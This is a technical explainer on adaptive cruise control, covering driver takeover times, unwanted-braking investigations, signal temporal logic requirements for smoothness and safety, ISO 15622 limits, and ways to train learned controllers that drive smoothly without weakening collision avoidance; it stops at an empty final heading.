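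For a van braking at 3 metres per second squared, this is about 3 seconds with plain cruise control and 4.8 with ACC. To avoid a crash, the driver using plain cruise control then has to brake at 3.4 metres per second squared, and the driver using ACC at 6.0. For the 35-metre gap in the worked example, the same values give 2.1 and 3.4 seconds, and 3.4 seconds is almost exactly the longest the driver can delay and still avoid a crash. This extrapolates well beyond the model's data, since every simulator run used the same speed and time gap, but 1.5 seconds looks optimistic for a failure that gives no warning.

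Drivers on real roads might take even longer. The participants saw the van brake every few minutes. The models' initial predictions, based on experiments with surprised drivers, were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds longer than the times in the simulator. None of the participants used ACC in their regular car, and it is unclear whether experience would make people quicker to spot a failure or more inclined to trust the system.

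Drivers can return to the controls quickly and still respond slowly to the hazard. In an experiment on taking over from automation, Louw et al. found that drivers who had been able to see less of the road resumed manual control more slowly, but this did not affect when they began to avoid the collision, which depended on how critical the situation had become. A test that only records when drivers touch the wheel or a pedal could therefore miss a delay in avoiding the collision.

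### When drivers switch ACC on and off

On the road, drivers often take control from ACC, mostly when the system has no fault. In *Learning Driver's Behavior to Improve Adaptive Cruise Control*, Rosenfeld, Bareket and colleagues analysed a field test in which 96 people each drove an equipped car for four weeks. The cruise control was conventional in the first week and adaptive in the other three. The researchers trained decision trees to predict when a driver would switch ACC on or off, using the traffic situation, the driver's age, sex, education and income, and a label for driving style.

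Personal information about drivers helped to predict when they switched ACC on. The basic model found 7 percent of these moments without it and 35 percent with it. It made almost no difference to predicting when drivers switched ACC off (35 percent against 37). To the researchers' surprise, switching off depended more on how quickly the ACC slowed the car than on the kind of driver.

This suggests that drivers most often switch ACC off during braking, whatever their usual driving style. But the basic model still missed almost two-thirds of the moments when people switched it off, and it does not show why they did so. Some may have disliked the braking, while others may have taken over because the traffic that made the ACC brake was about to become more than the system could handle.

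### Unexpected braking in production cars

ACC can also brake when there is nothing to brake for. The largest official inquiry into this covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened it in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). The regulator and Tesla had received 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates.

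Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is an average deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, well beyond the comfort limits for ordinary braking. The driver behind faces nearly the same problem as in the worked example. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by 3.8 metres in that time.

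NHTSA found no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. The agency closed the case, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but added that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

These drivers had an advantage over those in the Gothenburg simulator because they could feel the fault as soon as it began. When a system fails to brake, the driver has to notice that the expected braking has not happened. Unwanted braking may therefore be more alarming but still easier to control, at least for the person in the car.

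That failure also occurs in production vehicles. International Motors is recalling some of its MV trucks from the 2026 and 2027 model years because software may not apply the brakes when ACC requests braking, according to the notice reproduced in RecallDex's *Brakes May Fail to Activate with Adaptive Cruise Control*. Dealers will update the software.

Emergency braking systems, which are separate from ACC and usually brake harder, have a worse record. NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to unexpected emergency braking in Honda CR-V and Accord cars. In 2024 it upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is a more detailed stage of investigation and does not establish a defect. A second analysis, opened in 2025, covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* reports three crashes and eight injuries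 in these cars. The figures show that drivers cannot always control strong unwanted braking.

### What changes when the controller is learned

Drivers learn what their ACC does by using it. If it always starts braking half a second after the lead vehicle does, an attentive driver can tell after half a second that something is wrong. Adding 1.5 seconds to respond makes 2 seconds, by which time the car in the worked example has lost 6 metres of its gap to the lead vehicle. If the same system sometimes starts after half a second and sometimes after 2, the driver can't tell that it has failed until 2 seconds have passed. The driver then responds at 3.5 seconds, and the cars collide. Irregular timing therefore makes a failure harder to catch, even if the braking is adequate every time the system works.

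Learned controllers are more prone to such irregularity because a network can request a very different acceleration when its inputs have barely changed. Two situations that look identical to the driver may differ slightly in the radar or camera data, and the car may brake early in one and late in the other. Finding where the response changes sharply requires searching the network, so a driver discovers these changes only by encountering them on the road.

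An update can change the behaviour of every car that receives it at once. The Tesla inquiry offers evidence that system changes can make unexpected braking more or less common. NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla then released two software updates in early 2022 to address the braking, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity had also influenced the number of complaints, so the updates may not explain the whole decline. NHTSA did not attribute the braking to a learned component, though camera systems generally rely on neural networks to recognise vehicles.

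An improvement can also mislead drivers. After a year with an ACC that brakes early, a driver may mistake an update's later, smoother braking for a failure and override it. A driver used to late braking may make the opposite, more dangerous error of waiting too long to intervene when the system has failed. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to give approval-relevant software an identification number. Authorities can use this number to see that the software has changed, but drivers cannot learn from it how the car will now behave.

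Systems that adapt to their driver, like Hyundai's, change more gradually, so their usual driver may have time to adjust. Someone who borrows the car has not had that time and may expect it to brake like their own.

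## How are these criteria written so that they can be checked?

To test a car for smoothness, comfort and controllability, engineers have to turn each criterion into a statement about a recorded drive. The recording is a table with a row for each moment, often every 0.01 or 0.1 seconds, and columns for gap, speeds, acceleration and pedal positions. A program must be able to tell from the table whether the statement is true. It can't check "the car settles quickly" until someone adds a deadline and a distance that counts as settled.

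### Four requirements in signal temporal logic

Engineers commonly write such statements in signal temporal logic. It combines comparisons, such as "gap > 0", with "and", "or", "not" and windows of time. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, use it for systems controlled by neural networks. Two operators do most of the work:

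- always[a, b] means that the statement after it holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- eventually[a, b] means that it holds at one or more moments in that window.

For a 60-second drive behind a lead vehicle at constant speed, four requirements could read:

1. No collision: always[0, 60] (gap > 0)
2. Reach the target gap and stay near it: eventually[0, 15] always[0, 30] (|gap error| ≤ 2)
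3. Acceleration and jerk limits: always[0, 60] (−3.5 ≤ acceleration ≤ 2 and |jerk| ≤ 2.5)
4. At most one reversal: not eventually[0, 20] (acceleration > 0.3 and eventually[0, 20] (acceleration < −0.3 and eventually[0, 20] (acceleration > 0.3))), and the same with the signs swapped

In the second requirement, the 30 seconds start when the car enters the 2-metre band, which it must do within 15 seconds. The order of the operators matters because, with "always" first, the car would only have to be inside the band at some point in every 15 seconds, so a car that kept swinging through the band could pass.

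The fourth requirement rules out speeding up, slowing down and speeding up again. It allows one reversal because a car that starts too far back has to speed up and then slow to match the lead vehicle. The threshold of 0.3 metres per second squared filters out noise. In ordinary traffic the follower has to respond when the lead vehicle changes speed, so the requirement should apply only while the lead vehicle's speed is steady.

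### Why a 2-metre band does not prevent oscillation

A car can oscillate indefinitely and still meet the first three requirements, failing only the fourth. Suppose its gap error swings by 1.8 metres either way every six seconds, with a T of 1.5 seconds. The error never leaves the band. The car's acceleration swings between about +1.1 and −1.1 metres per second squared, and its jerk peaks at 1.1 metres per second cubed, so both are well within their limits. But the car switches between speeding up and slowing down 20 times a minute, and it oscillates at almost exactly the frequency that Lee and colleagues consider most likely to cause motion sickness.

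A narrower band would reduce the swings but not forbid them, and it would also fail a car that holds a steady but slightly wrong distance. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a requirement that separates the two faults. After a disturbance, the signal must enter a band around some constant value, whatever that value is, and stay there. In the paper's example, the band extends 0.5 either way, and the signal must enter it within 10 time units and stay for 8. The example signal varies by 1.25 even in its steadiest 8-unit stretch, so it misses the requirement by 1.25 / 2 − 0.5 = 0.125. Wang and colleagues' learned controller, which settled 27 centimetres from its target, would pass this kind of requirement on its gap but fail one that demanded accuracy to 10 centimetres.

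Dluhoš, Brim and Šafránek (2012) explain in *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* that signal temporal logic cannot compare a signal's value at one moment with its value at another, so it has no general way to require that each swing be smaller than the last. They add an operator that stores a value for later comparison, but note that ordinary signal temporal logic can describe some oscillations if the recording includes rates of change. ACC recordings include acceleration, which is why the fourth requirement needs no extra operator. Requiring the swings to die away would need one, and checking recordings then takes more computation, according to *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)* (2024).

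Even a formula designed to detect oscillation can miss it. *ST-Lib* (Kapinski, Jin and colleagues, 2016) is a library of templates for common signal shapes in car control systems. In *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*, Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) tested an adapted version of ST-Lib's oscillation template on 900 artificial signals. The template, which looks for a rise followed by a fall half a period later, found 49 percent of the oscillations, while a formula that looks for a peak in the signal's frequencies found 94 percent.

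Those oscillations repeated about once a second. ACC swings are much slower, and a frequency-based check needs a long recording to tell slow swings apart. It needs a window of about 42 seconds to distinguish a 13.6-second swing, like the distance-only controller's, from a 20-second one.

### The robustness value

A true-or-false result treats a near miss and a gross failure alike. The robustness value is a number that shows by how much a drive meets or breaks a requirement. Hashemi and colleagues use these rules:

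- For a comparison, take the margin, such as 2.5 − |jerk|.
- For "and" and "always", take the smallest value.
- For "or" and "eventually", take the largest.

"Not" reverses the sign. A positive result means that the drive meets the requirement, and a negative one that it breaks it.

Suppose that a car's jerk peaks at 2.1 metres per second cubed against a limit of 2.5, and that its gap error settles at 2.6 metres against a limit of 2. Dividing each margin by its limit gives

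jerk: (2.5 − 2.1) / 2.5 = +0.16

gap error: (2 − 2.6) / 2 = −0.3

combined: the lower of the two, −0.3

Without the division, the combined value would depend on the units. For example, a drive might have 0.5 metres to spare on gap error and 0.4 metres per second cubed on jerk, so jerk has the smaller margin. If the program stored the gap in kilometres but left jerk unchanged, the gap margin would become 0.0005 and would be the smaller one. The car would still pass because the sign stays the same, but an algorithm that uses the value to search for failures or train a controller would concentrate on a different requirement. Chalupa and colleagues recommend dividing by known operating bounds. The collision requirement needs a different scale because its limit is zero, and the desired gap is a reasonable choice.

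*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) instead uses a curve to map every margin to a value between −1 and 1. This keeps very large margins from dominating, but the result still depends on the units. A margin of 0.6 metres becomes 0.54, while the same margin written as 60 centimetres becomes 1.00.

Taking the minimum also hides information. The table shows the four requirements applied to the controllers from the worked example, with the lead vehicle at 20 metres per second and a final gap of 35 metres. The collision margin is divided by 35 metres, and the other margins are divided by their limits or thresholds.

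| Requirement | Distance-only (k₂ = 0) | Speed-matching (k₂ = 0.625) |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | +0.84 | +1.00 |
| Reach the target gap and stay | +0.68 | +0.98 |
| Acceleration and jerk limits | −19 | −19 |
| At most one reversal | −0.79 | +1.00 |
| Combined | −19 | −19 |

Both cars begin with a jerk of 50 metres per second cubed, and this one jolt determines both combined values. The last row alone therefore makes the controllers look equally bad, although only one of them oscillates. The distance-only car also passes the settling requirement easily, because its swings have shrunk by the deadline.

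The minimum also does not reflect how long a violation lasts. A car that is 2.6 metres from its desired gap for a tenth of a second during the 30-second window can score the same as one that is 2.6 metres away throughout. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) develops a measure based on averages. In an ordinary average, however, a long stretch of good driving can outweigh a dangerous moment. Reporting the value for each requirement separately, along with the time spent outside its limits, avoids most of the problem.

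### What ISO 15622 requires

ISO 15622, the international standard for ACC, covers only some of these criteria. The current edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), requires the shortest time gap a driver can select to be at least 0.8 seconds, which is 16 metres at 20 metres per second. For speeds above 8 metres per second, the car must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. An inspector checks the second rule by looking at the available settings, because a recorded drive shows only the one in use.

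The 0.8-second minimum also applies to systems that follow a vehicle to a standstill, for which ISO (2009) had required one second. The speed-matching controller is string-stable only when T is at least 1.27 seconds, so a car can comply with the time-gap rules and still amplify traffic waves.

When traffic changes, the gap may temporarily fall below the minimum, and the system must then restore it. The clause sets no deadline for this, so in signal temporal logic it becomes an "eventually" operator with no time bound, and no finite recording can show that a car has violated it.

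The rules on driver override are more specific. The previous edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2010), requires that pressing the brake switch ACC off, at least when the driver's braking demand is greater than the system's. The engine follows the greater power demand, whether the driver's or the ACC's. If the driver's is greater, the system must release the brakes immediately. The system may change the time gap automatically, for example in bad weather, but never to less than the minimum the driver has selected.

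That edition also sets fixed limits on automatic acceleration, braking and jerk. Later papers quote limits that depend on speed. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives such limits for acceleration and braking, which it attributes to ISO 15622, and *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives them for jerk.

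| Quantity | 2010 edition | Quoted limit at low speed | Quoted limit at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.5 m/s², averaged over 2 s | 5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Jerk as braking increases | 2.5 m/s³, averaged over 1 s | 5 m/s³ (below 5 m/s) | 2.5 m/s³ (above 20 m/s) |
| Acceleration | 2.0 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

The averaging windows make the 2010 limits less strict than they appear. Average jerk over one second is the change in acceleration during that second, so a car could go from no braking to 2.4 metres per second squared in a tenth of a second, a jerk of 24 metres per second cubed, and still comply if it then held that braking. It could also brake at 2 metres per second squared for a second, at 4.4 for the next second and then at 2 again, because no two-second average would exceed 3.2. The car that swings every six seconds also complies with all three limits.

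A new edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), will replace the 2018 edition. The draft reached the ballot stage on 12 May 2026, and Germany's public enquiry on it ran until 4 August.

### Raw or filtered jerk

A jerk limit is incomplete without a way to measure jerk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues judge comfort by the car's actual acceleration rather than the acceleration the controller requests, and calculate jerk as the change between successive samples divided by the time between them. The difference between requested and actual acceleration matters when a learned controller's requests change abruptly. In the worked example, the first request implies a jerk of 50 metres per second cubed, but passengers in a car with a lag of 0.5 seconds would feel about 10.

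This calculation also magnifies measurement errors. If each acceleration reading can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second squared in either direction, samples 0.1 seconds apart can add 2 metres per second cubed to the jerk. A true peak of 2.1 would then be measured as 4.1, turning a pass into a failure. Averaged over one second, the same errors add at most 0.2, but the average hides short jolts.

Mandrioli and colleagues measured how often noise changes a result by adding noise of 5 to 30 percent of each signal's range to simulated signals that their formulas had classified correctly. For settling time, noise changed the ordinary formula's result on 64 percent of the signals, always at the lowest noise level. High-frequency noise changed none of a frequency-based formula's results, but noise spread over all frequencies changed 57 percent of them. Filtering therefore works best when engineers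 know which frequencies contain the noise.

A specification should state the sampling interval, the filter and the averaging window along with the limit. Otherwise, two laboratories can test the same drive and disagree. Limits also vary widely between specifications. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023) uses a jerk limit of 10 metres per second cubed, four times ISO's 2010 figure.

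### Hard limits and emergencies

A comfort limit that applies at all times can cause a collision that another requirement forbids. In road tests for *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021), an ACC car with a loose braking limit stopped safely behind a stopped car. With a tighter limit it didn't brake in time, and the driver had to take over at 10 metres per second, when the gap was already unsafe. Acceleration limits also let the gap grow too large, and the cars then overshot the lead vehicle's speed while catching up.

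One solution is to suspend the comfort limits in an emergency. Behind a lead vehicle at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid a collision is

needed braking = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

The jerk requirement could then be written as always[0, 60] (if needed braking < 3, then |jerk| ≤ 2.5). A car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 40 metres ahead needs to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, so the comfort limit applies. If it is closing at 15 metres per second and the vehicle is 20 metres ahead, it needs to brake at 5.6 metres per second squared, so the limit does not apply.

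This exception rewards late braking, because a controller that waits too long creates an emergency in which the comfort limit no longer applies. A second requirement can prevent this by forbidding the controller from getting into situations that need braking of 3 or more, unless another vehicle has just cut in or braked hard. This matters particularly for a learned controller, because training will tend to exploit any exception that raises the reward.

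The specifier can also treat comfort as a preference, so that breaking a comfort limit lowers the score but doesn't make the drive fail. Adding up scores is risky, though, because a plan that ends in a collision can get a higher total than one that doesn't. For example, a plan with a collision margin of −0.05 and a comfort margin of +0.3 ends in a collision but totals 0.25, while a plan with margins of +0.2 and −1.0 avoids the collision and totals −0.8.

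*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) avoids this by ranking the requirements in strict order. The planner compares plans on the most important requirement first and moves to the next only if they tie. For ACC, a sensible order is collision avoidance, then the driver's ability to take over, then comfort, then accuracy of the gap. With this order, however, even a tiny improvement on a requirement ranked above comfort outweighs any amount of discomfort. Counting only violations limits this problem, because distance beyond the safe minimum doesn't improve a plan's score.

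Ranking the requirements is a value judgement that can't be derived from the logic. UN Regulation 171 has a similar ranking in its wording, with "shall" for some duties and "shall aim to" for others. Publishing the ranking would at least let a regulator see which requirement takes priority when two conflict.

### How much of controllability fits in a formula?

The car's side of controllability is easy to write down. An override requirement could be

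always[0, 60] (if the driver brakes harder than ACC, then eventually[0, 0.2] ACC is off)

where 0.2 seconds is an example. Similar statements can require a warning whenever the system switches itself off, or forbid it from suddenly releasing the brakes at that moment.

The time left for a driver to respond can also become a requirement. A program can calculate, at each moment of a recording, how long the driver could take to respond if the lead vehicle braked and ACC did nothing. In the earlier example of a silent ACC failure at 20 metres per second, a 35-metre gap left the driver about 3.4 seconds. ISO's shortest time gap, 16 metres at that speed, leaves 2.3 seconds. A requirement of at least 2.5 seconds would rule out that setting.

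But the 2.5 seconds is an assumption about how a driver responds, and the formula can't test whether it is right for drivers who notice a failure late or not at all. ISO 26262's controllability classes also depend on the share of drivers who can avoid harm, which no single recording can establish. Signal temporal logic can define success in each trial, such as "the driver brakes in time and the gap stays above zero", and researchers then count the successes across many drivers.

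Testers have to compare drives to check predictability, because a car with irregular braking times may still satisfy every requirement in each individual recording. They have to decide which drives would seem similar to the driver, pair them, and limit how much the braking times may differ within a pair.

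## How can smooth driving be built into a learned controller without weakening collision avoidance?

Engineers can use a written requirement to reject a jerky controller after training, but the requirement does not make a controller smooth. To do that, they can penalise jolts in the reward, train the network to change its output gradually, block uncomfortable actions, or add a second controller that prevents collisions. The more strictly a method enforces comfort, the more it matters what the car can still do in an emergency.

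### Squared and fourth-root penalties

A widely used car-following reward, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2020, penalises squared jerk divided by 3,600. *A Multi-Objective Adaptive Car-Following Framework for Autonomous Connected Vehicles* (Tayab, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the divisor is the square of the largest possible jerk. Its controller can request accelerations between −3 and 3 metres per second squared and updates the request every 0.1 seconds, so the largest possible jerk is 6 / 0.1 = 60 metres per second cubed, and 60² is 3,600.

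Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also divide jerk by its largest possible value. Their accelerations run from −4 to 2, so with 0.1-second steps the maximum is again 60. But they take the fourth root instead of the square:

squared penalty = (|jerk| / 60)²

fourth-root penalty = (|jerk| / 60)^(1/4)

Both run from 0 to 1, but they treat ordinary driving very differently.

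| Jerk (m/s³) | Squared penalty | Fourth-root penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 0.0017 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the jerk quadruples the squared penalty but raises the fourth-root penalty by only 19 percent, so the two can favour different manoeuvres. In the earlier example, a car raised its acceleration by 2 metres per second squared, either in one jump or over ten steps. The squared penalty is 0.11 for the jump and 0.011 for the gradual change, while the fourth-root penalty is 0.76 for the jump and 4.3 for the gradual change. A controller trained on the fourth-root term alone would score best by holding its acceleration constant and changing it in rare, large jumps. The term also penalises a small early correction almost as much as a large late one, which is a poor incentive for a car that should brake early. Kumar and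 colleagues' study is about road capacity and fuel use, so it does not show whether their controller drives this way.

The squared penalty has a different weakness. It is almost zero at the levels of jerk that passengers care about. At 2.5 metres per second cubed, the limit in ISO's 2010 standard, it is 0.0017. According to Liu, Ma and Lai (2024), in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, Zhu's reward also gives the car points at each step for keeping a time gap common among human drivers. By their formula, the best time gap is 1.26 seconds, which earns 0.66 points, nearly 400 times the penalty for a jerk of 2.5. Liu and colleagues cite a later benchmark in which Zhu's controller gave an uncomfortable ride on several sets of recorded traffic.

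### How weights trade comfort for progress

The weights in a reward determine how much of one objective can be traded for another. In Zhu's reward, following at 1.5 seconds instead of 1.26 lowers the reward by 0.05 points per step. A jerk of 13 metres per second cubed lowers it by the same amount, so training would allow a jerk of up to that size if it kept the car 0.24 seconds closer for one step. Multiplying the jerk term by 100 would reduce that limit to 1.3 metres per second cubed.

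*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* uses a heavier jerk penalty in its comfort mode, which leaves the squared jerk undivided and halves the points for speed and for a typical headway. The study tested this mode and a fast mode with no jerk penalty in 25 simulated city drives each. The comfort mode was 2.5 percent slower on average (4.40 against 4.51 metres per second), and its average time headway was 6.4 seconds instead of 3.0. Neither mode had a collision, although 25 drives without one are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11 percent. Because three weights changed at once, the jerk penalty may not be responsible for the longer headway. A headway of 6.4 seconds would also encourage other drivers to cut in on a multi-lane road.

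The main safety advantage of penalties is that they leave emergency braking available. Zhu's reward also penalises a time to collision below 4 seconds, and below about 1.5 seconds this penalty exceeds the largest possible jerk penalty. Kumar and colleagues deduct 50 points for a collision, before weighting. A well-trained policy should therefore jolt passengers if that avoids a crash. But as Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out, it will also jolt them for any other gain that outweighs the penalty, so a penalty makes uncomfortable driving rarer but does not rule it out.

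### Results on recorded traffic

Tayab and colleagues trained their controller on highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways. From these they took 12,541 stretches of driving in which one car followed another for at least 15 seconds. In simulation, the lead vehicle repeated its recorded movements and the learned controller drove the car behind.

| | Learned controller | Model predictive controller | Human drivers |
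|---|---|---|---|
| Average jerk | 0.12 m/s³ | 0.18 m/s³ | 0.34 m/s³ |
| Average time to collision | 8.45 s | 5.67 s | 6.12 s |

The learned controller had no collisions in testing. In stop-and-go traffic it braked harshly 1.2 times an hour, compared with 3.8 for the predictive controller. When Tayab and colleagues varied the weights one at a time, a heavier safety weight lengthened the time to collision but slightly increased jerk, and a heavier comfort weight reduced jerk.

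The predictive controller was a weak baseline for comfort. It predicted only two seconds ahead, and its cost function divided jerk by 60 before squaring it, so it too was penalized little for ordinary jerk.

The learned policy also had help in avoiding collisions. In training and testing, a fixed rule took over and braked at 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap fell below

safe gap = v × 1 second + (v² − w²) / 6

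where v is the car's speed and w the lead vehicle's. At 20 metres per second behind a vehicle doing 15, this is 49 metres. The absence of collisions is therefore a result for the policy and the rule together. The rule can also cause a jolt of its own: going from no braking to 3 metres per second squared in one step is a jerk of 30.

### Learning in a real car

In simulation, a controller can be trained for as long as the engineer likes without wearing out an engine. Puccetti (2023), in *Self-Learning Longitudinal Control for On-Road Vehicles*, instead trained a controller while it was driving a real BMW 740Li, and believes this is the first success of its kind. The car only had to hold a target speed, with no vehicle to follow. The feedback controller had to learn one number, which sets how strongly the car accelerates or brakes for a given speed error. An expert engineer had tuned this number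 to 0.5 by judging how the car felt.

On a straight, mostly level road at about 20 km/h, Puccetti's two algorithms both settled near 0.5. One took about two minutes and the other, which first learns a model of the car, took about five. To try out different actions, the algorithms added random changes of up to 0.5 metres per second squared to the requested acceleration every second. Much larger changes could have stopped the car or strained the engine. The ride is therefore rougher while a controller learns on the road.

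When Puccetti added a penalty for jerk in the commands, both algorithms learned slightly lower values, about 0.4 for the faster one (although Puccetti writes elsewhere in the thesis that this algorithm failed to converge). A lower value corrects speed errors more gently, so the penalty had the intended effect on real hardware. But the training route had a larger effect. Without the jerk penalty, repeated drives over a hill with slopes of up to 16 percent gave a value of about 0.7, so training on hilly roads might produce a harsher controller from the same reward.

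### Training the network to change its output gradually

A reward penalty affects the policy only through the critic's estimates. Shamass (2026) argues in *ZAPS-DA* that these estimates often don't reflect jitter. A heavy car smooths out rapid changes in its commands, so jittery and smooth commands produce almost the same motion and estimated reward.

Smoothness training therefore puts the penalty directly on the policy's output. The standard method is CAPS, which Mysore and colleagues developed and used on their drone. It adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

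λ₁ × |π(s) − π(s′)| + λ₂ × |π(s) − π(s + noise)|

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, s′ is the state one step later, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term penalises changes in action from one step to the next, and the second penalises different actions in nearly identical states.

*POISE* (2026) surveys the variations on this idea. Grad-CAPS penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes, so it does not penalise a steady increase in braking. This suits a car better than CAPS does, because comfortable braking has to build up over time. L2C2 compares only states about as far apart as two successive moments of driving. POISE itself smooths the critic, as Lee and colleagues' method does. *DAMPER* treats the weights differently, adjusting each smoothing step according to how well it aligns with the step that would raise the reward.

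Too much smoothing can weaken collision avoidance. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) warns that smoothing a policy over all possible states limits the range of behaviour it can learn. For ACC, the danger is a slow response to a sudden change. Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 40 metres ahead and brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared, the rate it needs to avoid a collision. Another car, travelling at the same speed as the vehicle ahead, cuts in and leaves a gap of 15 metres, so the required braking rises to 3.3 metres per second squared. If smoothing lets the requested braking change by only 0.05 metres per second squared for each metre the gap changes, braking rises to 2.5 at once and to no more than 3.25 as the gap closes, so the cars collide.

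CAPS doesn't impose such a strict bound, because it penalises average changes. But its first term also covers the moments just before and after a cut-in, so it penalises the response the car needs. If cut-ins are rare in training, the policy has little chance to learn to make an exception for them.

Shamass separates smoothness from the reward altogether. His method works in three steps:

1. An ordinary policy learns to drive, with no smoothness penalty.
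2. A filter smooths the recorded actions of that policy. Because it works on recordings, it can use the actions after each moment as well as those before it, so the smoothed version doesn't lag behind.
3. A second network learns to produce the smoothed actions from the current state alone, and this network drives the car.

Filtering the first policy's output on the road would be simpler, but an ordinary filter cannot use future actions. In steering, Shamass found that a filter strong enough to match his method's smoothness delayed commands by about 0.84 seconds. A delay that long in speed control would threaten string stability, which the speed-matching controller loses at a lag of about 0.75 seconds.

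In a driving simulator, the second network reduced throttle jitter by a factor of three to five, with no significant change in crashes. Shamass also tested it on a simulated car-following task that included steering. Failures (crashes or losing the lead vehicle) fell from three in 150 runs to one in 150, or from 2.0 to 0.7 percent. These are too few failures to show that smoothing made the car safer, but there was no sign that it made the car less safe.

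### Commanding jerk instead of acceleration

A policy can also choose the jerk, as TreeIRL does. Limiting the jerk values it can choose from then limits the jerk of every request, however erratic its choices are.

The drawback is that each choice has less effect. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a jerk limit of 2.5 metres per second cubed, a policy that commands jerk needs 12 braking choices in a row to reach a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, while a policy that commands acceleration needs one. Early in training, when choices are close to random, a policy that picks from −2.5, 0 and +2.5 would make those 12 choices in a row about once in 530,000 attempts. It would rarely brake firmly, so it would struggle to learn when firm braking helps.

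Having the policy choose jerk also makes it harder to tell which choice led to a good result. Jerk changes acceleration, which changes speed, which changes the gap, so the benefit of a good choice may appear seconds later. The effect of a choice depends on the car's current acceleration. With zero jerk, a cruising car keeps cruising and a car that is braking hard keeps braking hard. The policy therefore needs the current acceleration as an input, and it has to start releasing the brakes well before the braking should end.

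Rothenhäusler and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. Without comfort limits, 1.16 percent of vehicles that commanded jerk collided, compared with 0.48 percent of those that commanded acceleration. With limits based on aggressive human driving, the collision rates were 1.79 percent for vehicles that commanded jerk and 1.65 percent for those using their own method. The second comparison is less clear because the version that commanded jerk used a single, conservative set of jerk values at all speeds.

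### Removing uncomfortable actions

Rothenhäusler and colleagues' own method, Comfort by Construction, keeps acceleration as the action but changes the list of choices at every step. The full method handles steering as well. For acceleration alone, it works like this:

1. Take the car's acceleration in the previous step.
2. Calculate which accelerations the car can reach in the next 0.1 seconds without exceeding the jerk limit.
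3. Remove any that exceed the limits on acceleration and braking.
4. Spread the policy's seven choices over the range that remains, with the previous acceleration in the middle.
5. Let the policy choose one, and repeat.

If the car is braking at 1 m/s² and the jerk limit is 2.5 m/s³, the acceleration can change by up to 0.25 m/s² in one step, so the seven choices run from −1.25 to −0.75 m/s², about 0.08 apart. The middle choice always keeps the current acceleration. Because the same choice stands for different accelerations at different moments, the policy also receives the previous action and the limits of the range as inputs.

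A simpler design would keep a fixed list of choices, such as −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and move any outside the range to its nearest edge. In this example, the seven choices would shrink to three: −1.25, −1 and −0.75. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this "grid collapse". It leaves the policy with little fine control, particularly in steering at high speed.

The policies were trained on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested on another 10,000, each lasting 9.1 seconds. All vehicles in a scene used the same policy. Policies without comfort limits exceeded the jerk limit by up to 4,513 percent, and their abrupt last-second manoeuvres helped keep their collision rate low. With the new method, violations fell below 1 percent of steps according to the paper's abstract, and below 0.01 percent according to its conclusion. The worst jerk with this method exceeded the limit by 0.26 percent.

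| | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| No comfort limits | 98.74% | 0.48% |
| "Aggressive" limits, adapted choices | 96.89% | 1.65% |
| "Aggressive" limits, fixed list | 96.77% | 1.68% |
| "Normal" limits, adapted choices | 92.73% | 2.27% |
| "Normal" limits, fixed list | 92.51% | 2.12% |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that the limits have little effect on performance, since about 2 percentage points fewer vehicles reached their goals under the "aggressive" limits. But the collision rate more than tripled, which is harder to dismiss. Adapting the choices made only a small difference, and the fixed list had fewer collisions under the "normal" limits.

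A limit also doesn't make the car drive gently within it. Under the "aggressive" limits, the policy's acceleration was between the "normal" and "aggressive" limits on about 74 percent of steps. The reward covered little more than collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, so nothing encouraged gentler driving. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend combining a limit that excludes unacceptable actions with a reward that shapes the driving style within that limit.

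### A limit that made collisions more common

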